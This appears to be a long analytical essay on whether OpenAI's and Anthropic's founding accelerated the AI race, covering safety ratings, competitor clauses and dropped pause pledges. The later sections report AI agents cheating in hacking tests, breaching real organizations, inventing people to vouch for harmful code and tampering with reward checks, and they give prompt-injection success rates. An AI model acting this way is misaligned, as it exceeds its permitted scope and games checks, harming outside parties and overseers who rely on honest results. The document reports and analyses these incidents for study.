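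Many mistakes in AI can still be corrected. A lab that releases a chatbot too early can usually withdraw or retrain it, much as a biologist can deposit a better protein structure. While systems are this weak, later work can partly repair the damage done by an entrant that makes everyone hurry. That repair becomes impossible once a system is capable enough to resist it, and labs racing toward that point may not know exactly where it is.

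## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's entry did to the AI race

Fear that someone worse would win the race helped launch OpenAI, as it had the atomic bomb project. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk by email that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A year earlier Google had bought DeepMind, the laboratory that aimed most openly at human-level AI.

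The emails came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* collects them. Altman wanted to begin with seven to ten people, pay them as a start-up would, and give the technology to a foundation with five governors. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He assumed AI would be built and wrote about who should build it first.

In December 2015, OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years (OpenAI, 2015). Its researchers would publish their work and share any patents with the world. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted a version of the press release in which OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the copy on OpenAI's own website lacks the word "safely".

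The non-profit received about a seventh of the $1 billion pledged. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Musk gave under $45 million and all other donors together gave just over $90 million.

OpenAI probably did little to speed up AI in those first years, because its main asset was people who would have worked on the same problems elsewhere. DeepMind saw it as a rival for staff. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Altman's warning that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to "try to kill it". A bidding war like this raises researchers' pay without speeding up research much, though high pay eventually draws more people into a field.

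### From a small non-profit to GPT-3

OpenAI had a much larger effect on speed once it began to spend heavily on computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and built the company a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips. OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book about OpenAI that researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips a large training run.

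The people who pushed hardest for this included future founders of Anthropic. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic credits several of them with working out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computation and data, and says the same team led the training of GPT-3. Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up as fast as it could but withhold the results, so that it could use its lead to work on safety. OpenAI nevertheless published the scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper, and in 2020 it began selling access to the model. Competitors with enough money could now see that buying more computation and data would improve their models.

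Hao's reporting also bears on whether others would have done this anyway. She writes that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such an uncertain project. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not commit money on that scale until ChatGPT had shown that the investment could pay off.

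If she is right, Altman may have been correct that someone would build advanced AI but badly wrong about when. Some critics of the safety-minded labs guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. But Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and according to Anthropic's statement, the computation used in the largest training runs had grown tenfold a year since the mid-2010s, well before GPT-3. So somebody was going to notice how much scale improved the models. The critics' guess depends on how long Google's managers would have kept refusing their own researchers, which nobody knows.

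Delaying a chatbot by three years also does not delay advanced AI by three years. Chips would have kept improving, so a late starter could have scaled up quickly and made up much of the lost time. People at OpenAI called this a *hardware overhang* and feared it because sudden progress gives society less time to react. Paul Christiano, who led safety research there, later judged that the overhang had been real. He guessed that using it up early did more good than all the direct safety work that researchers would have added if AI had advanced more slowly.

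The critics reply that early spending also creates hardware. Microsoft built more data centres to serve OpenAI, and Nvidia made more chips to fill them. This is a good objection, although it leaves open how much of the overhang demand outside AI would have created anyway.

### Anthropic's founding

Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues. Many OpenAI employees took the departure as a rebuke to Altman. In May 2021 Amodei and his colleagues announced that their new company, Anthropic, had raised $124 million. Amodei later described the plan as a bet on "scaling plus safety" (Matuschak, *Anthropic AI*).

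The founders also felt they had to hurry. One told Hao that scaling laws meant the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, so anyone who wanted to start a rival was "on a clock". Faster progress therefore helped cause Anthropic's entry, which makes it harder to say how much the entry sped up progress.

The 2021 split divided about the same number of experienced researchers between two companies. OpenAI had to replace some of the people who knew most about training large models, and Anthropic had to rebuild tools its founders had already built. This may even have slowed the field at first, but that changed as both companies grew.

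### The rumour about Claude and the launch of ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It kept the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and generally did not publish work on making models stronger, because it did not want to speed up the field. It began to deploy Claude in 2023, when the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. This is one of the industry's clearest cases of commercial restraint, since an earlier release could have brought Anthropic fame and investors.

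It may not have prevented a race. In June 2026 Reuters reported, in an article reprinted by Inside Retail, that Altman heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and told his staff to hurry out one of their own. Reuters attributed this to four people familiar with the matter, one of whom recalled the change of plan as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November.

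But the same account also suggests that the rumour brought the launch forward by three or four months, and that OpenAI would have released ChatGPT or something like it anyway. OpenAI already had two such projects, a "super-assistant" and a chat interface that the co-founder John Schulman was building. At one point its managers had considered launching the assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4.

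There are reasons to doubt even that much. The four sources are anonymous, and they gave their accounts from memory more than three years after the events, when the two companies were competing for the same investors. OpenAI might also have hurried for other reasons, such as wanting to try a chat product on the public before giving it a stronger model. Still, the abandoned March plan makes the story more believable, because people inventing a story about the rivalry would have had little reason to include it. When observers first debated the question in 2023, with only hearsay to go on, one who suspected a link put its probability at about 30 percent. The Reuters account should raise that estimate to well above 50 percent.

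In the simple race, incumbents might ignore a small newcomer until it came close. But OpenAI seems to have reacted to a rumour about Anthropic before the company had released a chatbot. A careful lab can control what it publishes and sells, but not what its rivals hear about it. In fairness to Anthropic, OpenAI chose to launch, and a public demonstration of Claude would have started the race sooner. These points affect who deserves the blame, but they don't change the effect of Anthropic's entry, because OpenAI would have had no such rumour to react to if Anthropic had not existed.

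### Google's response

ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. According to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, Google then declared a "code red", Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, and China's technology companies rushed to build their own chatbots. Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Google then merged its two main AI labs into Google DeepMind, which built the Gemini models.

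Sarah Myers West, who runs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the AI race a "race to the bottom" in the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood them. There were some grounds for this worry: in February 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot based on GPT-4 into its search engine, and within days the chatbot was insulting and threatening some users.

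ChatGPT was mostly a new way to use a model that OpenAI already had, so its release did not make models much more capable. But it showed investors and managers that people would pay for such models, and they spent money on making stronger ones. Within months, a race over products became a race over capability. The release is also the clearest evidence of how an incumbent responds to an entrant in AI. OpenAI had entered to keep Google from building powerful AI first, and its success led Google to concentrate its researchers and chips on the same goal. In the simple race, this response pushes OpenAI's diversion share below zero, as happened when Celera entered against the Human Genome Project.

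### Claude 3 and the promise to stay behind

For its first three years, Anthropic seemed to accept not being in the lead. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the company's 2023 statement, reported an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack to keep its research relevant, "but not at the actual front". Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed after talks with Amodei that this was company policy. Some employees later said that it had been a priority in those years, but that the company had never committed to it.

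In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as stronger than its rivals' best models. Many people who worried about AI risk thought that Anthropic had broken its word and that OpenAI would now race harder. The more careful critics reasoned that if OpenAI wanted to release its next model three months earlier, it would be more likely to shorten safety testing and product testing than training, because the model had to beat Claude 3.

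Those who defended the release of Claude 3 doubted that it would change OpenAI's plans much. GPT-4 was already a year old, and OpenAI was presumably working on its successor as fast as it could. Google had published strong results for Gemini Ultra before Claude 3 appeared, so OpenAI was already under some pressure. A company also can't easily turn safety researchers into capability researchers, who have different skills and often different motives. One defender estimated that the release would speed up rivals by about three months at worst, since they might learn from Claude 3 which research directions were worth pursuing.

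OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3 came out. That rules out the most alarming prediction, that OpenAI would rush out a successor within months. But OpenAI released several smaller models in between, and nobody outside the company knows how long it would otherwise have tested them.

The dispute also concerned trust. A lab that says it will stay behind gives its rivals a reason to relax, but if it then moves ahead, they learn not to believe it next time. In *Racing to Ruin*, such distrust was enough to keep two firms racing. Anthropic may have had good reasons to change its mind, since a lab in second place has less influence and less money for safety research, but it never announced the change.

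### How much of Anthropic's effort was new

Whether Anthropic sped up the race depends partly on where its people and money would otherwise have gone. Nearly all of its founders came from OpenAI. Most of its initial $124 million probably would not have gone to a rival, because it came largely from investors who wanted a safer lab. By 2026 Anthropic had grown so much that researchers from rival labs could have made up only a minority of its staff. Much of its later money came from Amazon and Google, and Google might otherwise have spent some of what it invested on its own models.

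The next table gives rough estimates of this, weighting people and capital equally. The ranges are judgements because neither company has published the figures needed to calculate them.

| | Talent taken from rivals | Capital taken from rivals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80–100% | 0–20% | 40–60% |
| 2026 | 20–40% | 10–30% | 15–35% |

Chips complicate the estimate because the supply in any given year is limited, so every chip Anthropic rents is one that a rival cannot use. Over a few years, though, manufacturers respond to demand. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, describes Google and Amazon increasing production of their own chips to meet demand from American labs, presumably including Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's computing power is therefore probably new to the field, at least over several years.

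The table also leaves out the rivals' response. In Gan's model, other labs speed up by 20 or 30 percent of the speed the entrant adds. Subtracting this leaves a diversion share of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 in 2021 and between −0.15 and 0.15 now. In the central case of the simple race, an entrant with the 2021 share could have up to 0.55 to 0.70 times its rivals' risk and still do good. An entrant with the current share would need to stay below 0.43 to 0.58 times. Per dollar, Anthropic's early growth sped up the field less than its later growth did.

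This treats the people who left OpenAI as interchangeable with other researchers, but they were among the staff most worried about safety, and their departure may have made OpenAI less careful. If so, part of the difference in how careful the two companies are comes from careful people moving from one to the other, which helps the world much less than making more people careful would.

### How close the race is now

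Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. In late 2024, according to Reuters, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, after he saw OpenAI's success with them. A year later the positions reversed. Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool, and OpenAI put more resources into its own coding product and into selling to businesses. Quartz compared the changes in the lead to musical chairs. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, told Reuters that people now bet on each lab answering the other's releases.

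OpenAI and Anthropic also raced to go public. OpenAI had told some investors that it might list its shares as early as September 2026, but Anthropic filed first, on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman clashed with his finance chief over whether OpenAI could be ready so soon. The listings don't directly concern safety, but companies that rush to list for fear of coming second may also rush their safety testing.

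Revenue is a rough measure of each company's strength. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in the same month, and unnamed sources put it near $70 billion by late September. The figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price customers pay through Amazon and Google, while OpenAI leaves out Microsoft's share. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates revenue by billions of dollars.

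By this measure, Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started with $124 million, is now about as likely to win as OpenAI. If Google is their only equal, Anthropic's win probability is about a third, and if two more labs are also serious contenders, it is a fifth. In the simple race, these probabilities correspond to an entrant with half or a quarter of the incumbents' combined speed. Chinese labs seem to be less of a threat for now. Anthropic says American models are at least several months ahead, and cites an estimate that tighter export controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

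The strategy was meant to give Anthropic a high chance of winning, and it has. But the same figures show a very tight race. The advantage of a careful winner grows with its lead, because a lead gives it time to test, and no company now seems to have much of a lead.

### Anthropic's later case, and the replies

Anthropic originally justified its entry by the need to study the largest models and the hope that rivals would copy its safety practices. By 2026 it was also making arguments about the race between countries. *2028* calls for the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly because, it argues, companies in a neck-and-neck race feel pressure to release models faster "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures", and governments hesitate to regulate.

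This is race tightening, and critics can make the same argument about Anthropic. If a Chinese lab close behind makes American companies careless, an American lab close behind presumably does too. Anthropic could answer that the US government can bind two American companies, while no government can bind labs in both countries, but that difference matters only once the government acts.

The paper also warns against calling the competition a race, because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage instead. Anthropic may well be right, but the case for a careful lab entering is strongest if one side can win for good.

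The broadest criticism is that people who feared the existing labs have repeatedly created new ones, which others then came to fear. DeepMind's early backers included people worried about AI risk. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman. If the pattern holds, the founders of the next careful lab probably already work at Anthropic. An entrant's risk gap therefore has to last until advanced AI arrives, and OpenAI, the one case with a long enough record, is discouraging, at least to the people who left it.

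Some defenders of Anthropic's entry regard OpenAI's founding as a mistake, because it gave Google its first serious rival, but Anthropic's as a good choice, because the race already existed. They say Anthropic's entry should be compared with a world in which OpenAI and Google lead without it, and ask whether that world would have as much safety research or as much cooperation with government testers. The speed that Anthropic added to the race does not settle that question.

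Critics reply that stopping two labs is easier than stopping three, so each additional company makes any later agreement harder, even if it behaves well. They also suspect later entrants, such as Musk's xAI, raised money more easily because the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic had made investors eager. Others think ChatGPT alone would have been enough to make investors eager.

Careful people could also have tried to change an existing lab. One commenter on the Musk emails observed that founders of this type seem to give surprisingly little thought to joining and improving someone else's project, since they tend to believe they can do the most important thing better than anyone else. Amodei nearly took over an existing lab in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and its directors briefly talked to Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. The directors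 soon moved on, and OpenAI reinstated Altman within days. A merger would have removed a competitor and put the careful lab's leader in charge of the largest lab, but it might also have driven many of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft or to new companies.

### Whether restraint spread in 2026

By September 2026, people inside the leading labs were publicly asking for restraint. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. He wrote in a post, which Axios quoted, that "neither company is acting responsibly".

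On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators to work inside the labs, for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

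This is the best example so far of the race to the top that Amodei described, with a rival copying a safety measure within days. It is still a promise, and it covers inspection rather than speed. Inspection could still help, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms can keep to a safe pace more easily when each can see what the other is building.

OpenAI did slow down in some ways. In August it paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press reported that in late September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after disclosing that agents had probed American government websites. Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The accidents explain these pauses better than Anthropic's example does, since the August pause came before Amodei's essay.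 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on what the government called super intelligence. According to the Associated Press, they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The same day, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already explained why the government opposed a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

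So the labs agreed on who may examine their work, but on little about how fast to do it. Competition had also been pushing them away from restraint. Anthropic had loosened its safety policy earlier in the year, which led Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, to say that it was dropping its "veneer of safety", according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, even as its leaders called for restraint.

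### What the estimates assume

The guesses about acceleration range from a few months to a few years and lead to very different conclusions. The next table applies them to the simple race, in which safety research lowers the risk of a later system by about 18 percent a year. The assumptions are that risk would have been 20 percent without the acceleration and that the entrant is half as dangerous as an incumbent on the same date. The last column gives the win probability the entrant would need to make up for the acceleration alone.

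| Claim | Time lost | Risk if an incumbent wins | Win probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 showed rivals what to work on | 3 months | 21.0% | 10% |
| A rumour about Claude hastened ChatGPT | 3.5 months | 21.2% | 11% |
| OpenAI hastened a product like ChatGPT, and later developers would have made up two thirds of the delay | 1 year | 24.4% | 36% |
| The same, with nothing made up | 3 years | 36.4% | 90% |

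By these figures, Anthropic's known contributions are small enough that a careful lab with a fair chance of winning could outweigh them, while OpenAI's could be too large for almost any lab to outweigh. All four rows probably overstate the harm, though, because they assume that delaying a product would delay advanced AI by the same amount, or by the stated fraction of it. Assuming a constant rate of safety learning also overstates the harm, if Amodei is right that researchers could have learned little about loss of control from the weak models of those years. But the table also leaves out harm that nobody has tried to estimate, such as the steady pressure from another strong competitor since 2023, which may matter more than any single launch.

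### Why nobody has measured the effect

Hill and Stein could compare thousands of proteins, some with many rival research teams and some with few. There is only one AI industry, and both companies entered it, so researchers can't observe how the race would have gone without them.

Too much else changed in the same years to isolate the effect of the labs' entry. Between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT, Google researchers invented the transformer, chips became far cheaper to use, and technology companies became rich enough to spend tens of billions on a single bet. In the two years after ChatGPT, new labs appeared in America and China while the older ones reorganized. Any of these could account for faster progress. And since Anthropic's founders started the company when they did because progress was fast, even a perfect correlation between entry and speed would be weak evidence of which caused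 the other.

The effects of the two entries also overlap. Without OpenAI, Amodei would have had no team to lead out of it and into Anthropic, so Anthropic's effect on the race is partly due to OpenAI's entry.

The most useful evidence comes from plans made before a rival appeared, such as OpenAI's idea of a March 2023 launch or the Human Genome Project's original deadline, because they record what people intended before they heard the news. Lawsuits have already made some of these documents public. More may come out as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public, since they will have to tell investors how much they spend on research and computing. A company's early budgets would show whether it increased spending when its rival moved.

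## How much more careful the careful lab is

The break-even condition depends on the risk gap as well as on how much the new lab speeds up the race. In the simple race, this gap is expressed as k, the entrant's danger as a fraction of an incumbent's. Nobody can observe k, because no lab has built a decisive system yet. Outsiders can instead look at how experts grade the labs, what the labs promise in writing, and how their current models behave in tests. Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, the clearest example of a careful entrant, and the two rivals whose place it would most likely take, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

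### Scorecards

The latest broad rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, from whistleblower policies to tests for dangerous capabilities, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, with no fixed formula for weighing the indicators. A company's score is its average grade over the six areas, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

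| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

The other four companies, three Chinese and one French, scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

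Anthropic scores 0.38 points higher than OpenAI, slightly more than the step from a C to a C+. Going by the letter grades, more than half of that lead comes from governance and information sharing. Both companies got a D+ in existential safety, the category most relevant to the risk gap. It covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

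Anthropic's lead has also shrunk. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Anthropic's score has hardly changed since, but its lead over OpenAI, then 0.54 points, has narrowed, and its lead over Google DeepMind has fallen from 0.88 to 0.65. The indicators changed somewhat between editions, so the smaller changes may mean nothing. If the rivals improved by copying Anthropic, that counts in favour of its entry. But their improvement also makes an incumbent's win less dangerous, which reduces the benefit of a careful lab winning instead.

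Other ratings rank the same companies differently on the items that matter most here. AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Anthropic 27 percent overall, Google DeepMind 21 and OpenAI 17. About a fifth of the weight goes to preventing scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Google DeepMind scored 8 percent on that item, Anthropic 3 and OpenAI 2. Google DeepMind also led on planning, and Anthropic led overall mainly because of its risk assessments and its contribution to safety research.

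SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the safety frameworks that companies publish. It uses 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and a company gets zero on any criterion its framework doesn't mention. In 2025 Anthropic scored 35 percent and OpenAI 33. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities compile, covers only disclosure. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell by 18 points between 2024 and 2025, perhaps partly because the criteria changed, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking.

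These ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify the companies' claims and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a lab's safety culture. A lab that discloses more can outscore another that does the same work. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the summer's accidents.

### Promises that depend on the rivals

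In a safety framework, a lab sets out which safeguards it must add if its models develop particular dangerous capabilities. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compared the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. At least six companies had clauses that weighed the risk from their own models against what competitors or others had already made available. Four of these clauses are below.

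| Company | What its framework allowed in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones. It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
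| Google DeepMind | It could lower its security if publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security. |
| Meta | A model counted as critical only if a given disaster would not happen without that particular model. |

Microsoft and Amazon had vaguer versions of the clause. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was much stricter. It let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024.

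Anthropic's stated reason was that it would add little danger once a rival had released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. This is plausible for misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon can go to the laxer lab. But Williams and colleagues point out that the person may not know which lab is laxer, or may get further by combining two models. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because if one risky model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the danger.

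The clause is also hard to reconcile with the argument for entry. A careful lab joins the race on the claim that its own care will decide the outcome if it wins, but relaxing because a rival is careless implies that its care no longer makes much difference. Both can be true only at different times, so the clause would have to apply to today's systems, while several labs' models are in use at once, and expire before anyone builds the decisive system. None of the quoted clauses includes such a limit.

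The clause is also hard to apply honestly, because a lab must judge how capable a rival's model is and how well the rival has protected it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was not yet certain whether its own model had crossed one of its thresholds. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to overrate the rival's model and underrate the rival's safeguards, and either mistake would let it take fewer precautions.

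### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and wrote that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning follows from the argument for entry, since a careful lab that stops alone hands the lead to labs that carry on. Anthropic had used a similar argument in 2025 to justify lowering individual safeguards.

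The new policy relies more on published roadmaps and risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still judged it the most detailed of any lab's. But one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

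A pledge to pause may account for more of the risk gap than everything else in a safety policy. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy, hard but solvable, or practically impossible. No lab causes a disaster if it is easy, and every winner causes one if it is impossible. If it is hard but solvable, an incumbent causes a disaster 50 percent of the time and the careful lab 20 percent of the time. An incumbent's overall risk is then 50 percent and the careful lab's is 40 percent, so k is 0.8, even though the careful lab is two and a half times as safe in the only case where skill makes a difference.

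Now suppose the careful lab, once in front, would recognize the impossible case half the time, stop, and persuade the others to stop. Its overall risk falls to 23 percent and k to 0.47. In the central case of the simple race, entry helps only if k is below 0.5, so this readiness to stop turns a harmful entry into a helpful one. Anthropic would reply that the others might not stop, in which case k stays at 0.8 whatever it has pledged. Dropping the pledge therefore did little harm unless another lab would have followed Anthropic in stopping, in which case it did a great deal.

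### How a tight race uses up the risk gap

Suppose a lab has a relative risk of 0.4 when it applies all its safeguards and 0.9 when it keeps only slightly ahead of its rivals' standards. If it relaxes in a fraction f of the races it wins, its average relative risk is 0.4 + 0.5f. That reaches the limit of 0.5 when f is one fifth, so a lab that applies all its safeguards in four out of five wins can still bring no net benefit.

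If the careful lab wins, it is also likely to win when it is most tempted to relax its precautions, with a rival a few weeks behind. Labs with roughly equal chances will often win in those conditions. A lab that leads by a year doesn't need the clause that lets it relax, and a lab that trails badly seldom wins. Anthropic's condition for pausing is a significant lead, which no company seems to have at the moment.

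The players in Polborn's model converge without written clauses, so the clauses aren't needed to produce this result. They do make the process more visible, and OpenAI's requirement that it announce any change could help regulators notice weakening safeguards early. The clauses may also restrain incumbents, because a newcomer that keeps its safeguards high gives them no excuse to lower theirs. A careful entrant therefore tightens the race less through these clauses than a careless one would.

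### The same tests for different labs

Some evidence comes from testing several labs' models in the same way. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The results were mixed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated criminals. OpenAI found that Claude was good at following complicated instructions but easier to trick in certain ways, and that it refused up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

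The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking challenges with rules about which systems they may attack. A model cheats if it does something the rules forbid or leaves the area it was meant to stay in. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that every model cheated some of the time, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI infers that a developer's training methods, including its alignment work, affect how often its models cheat. If so, a careful lab's models could cheat noticeably less.

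ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*, a summary of news reports, gives figures for two of the five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 37, or 7.8 percent. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the same rate for GPT-5.4.

A month later the comparison went the other way. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models, in which some agents acted against real people and organizations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos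 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Counting runs is fairer than counting actions, because most of the actions came from one long episode. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. If they had been, chance alone would have produced a difference this large between the models about one time in fifty.

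The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and given the agents open internet access. As OpenAI points out, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use it. Some had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

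The newest comparison, which covers more companies, comes from a tracker that the AI security firm Gray Swan launched late in 2026. The tracker includes reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives examples such as skipping a required check and tampering with the code that marks the work. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate of reward hacking across 25 scenarios was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

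Google did much better on a different test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. The attacks succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time, the lowest rate of any model, with Anthropic's close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 64.7 percent for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and 94.3 percent for one of Nvidia's. So Anthropic and OpenAI differ by a few points, and which does better depends on the test, but both differ much more from some other developers.

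### Accidents and pauses in 2026

Both companies had accidents. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier the same month. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated that attack in August and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

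OpenAI had the larger accident, but that doesn't show it was the more careless company. The number of known accidents depends on how many agents a lab runs, how freely it lets them act, how hard it looks for accidents afterwards and whether it discloses them. If outsiders punished every lab that reported an accident, the labs that reported none would look the most careful.

The companies' reactions are more informative, because stopping sets a company back. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.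 *Anthropic has some alignment problems* links that pause to the discovery that some of the training was teaching models to behave badly. Both companies also brought in METR or planned to.

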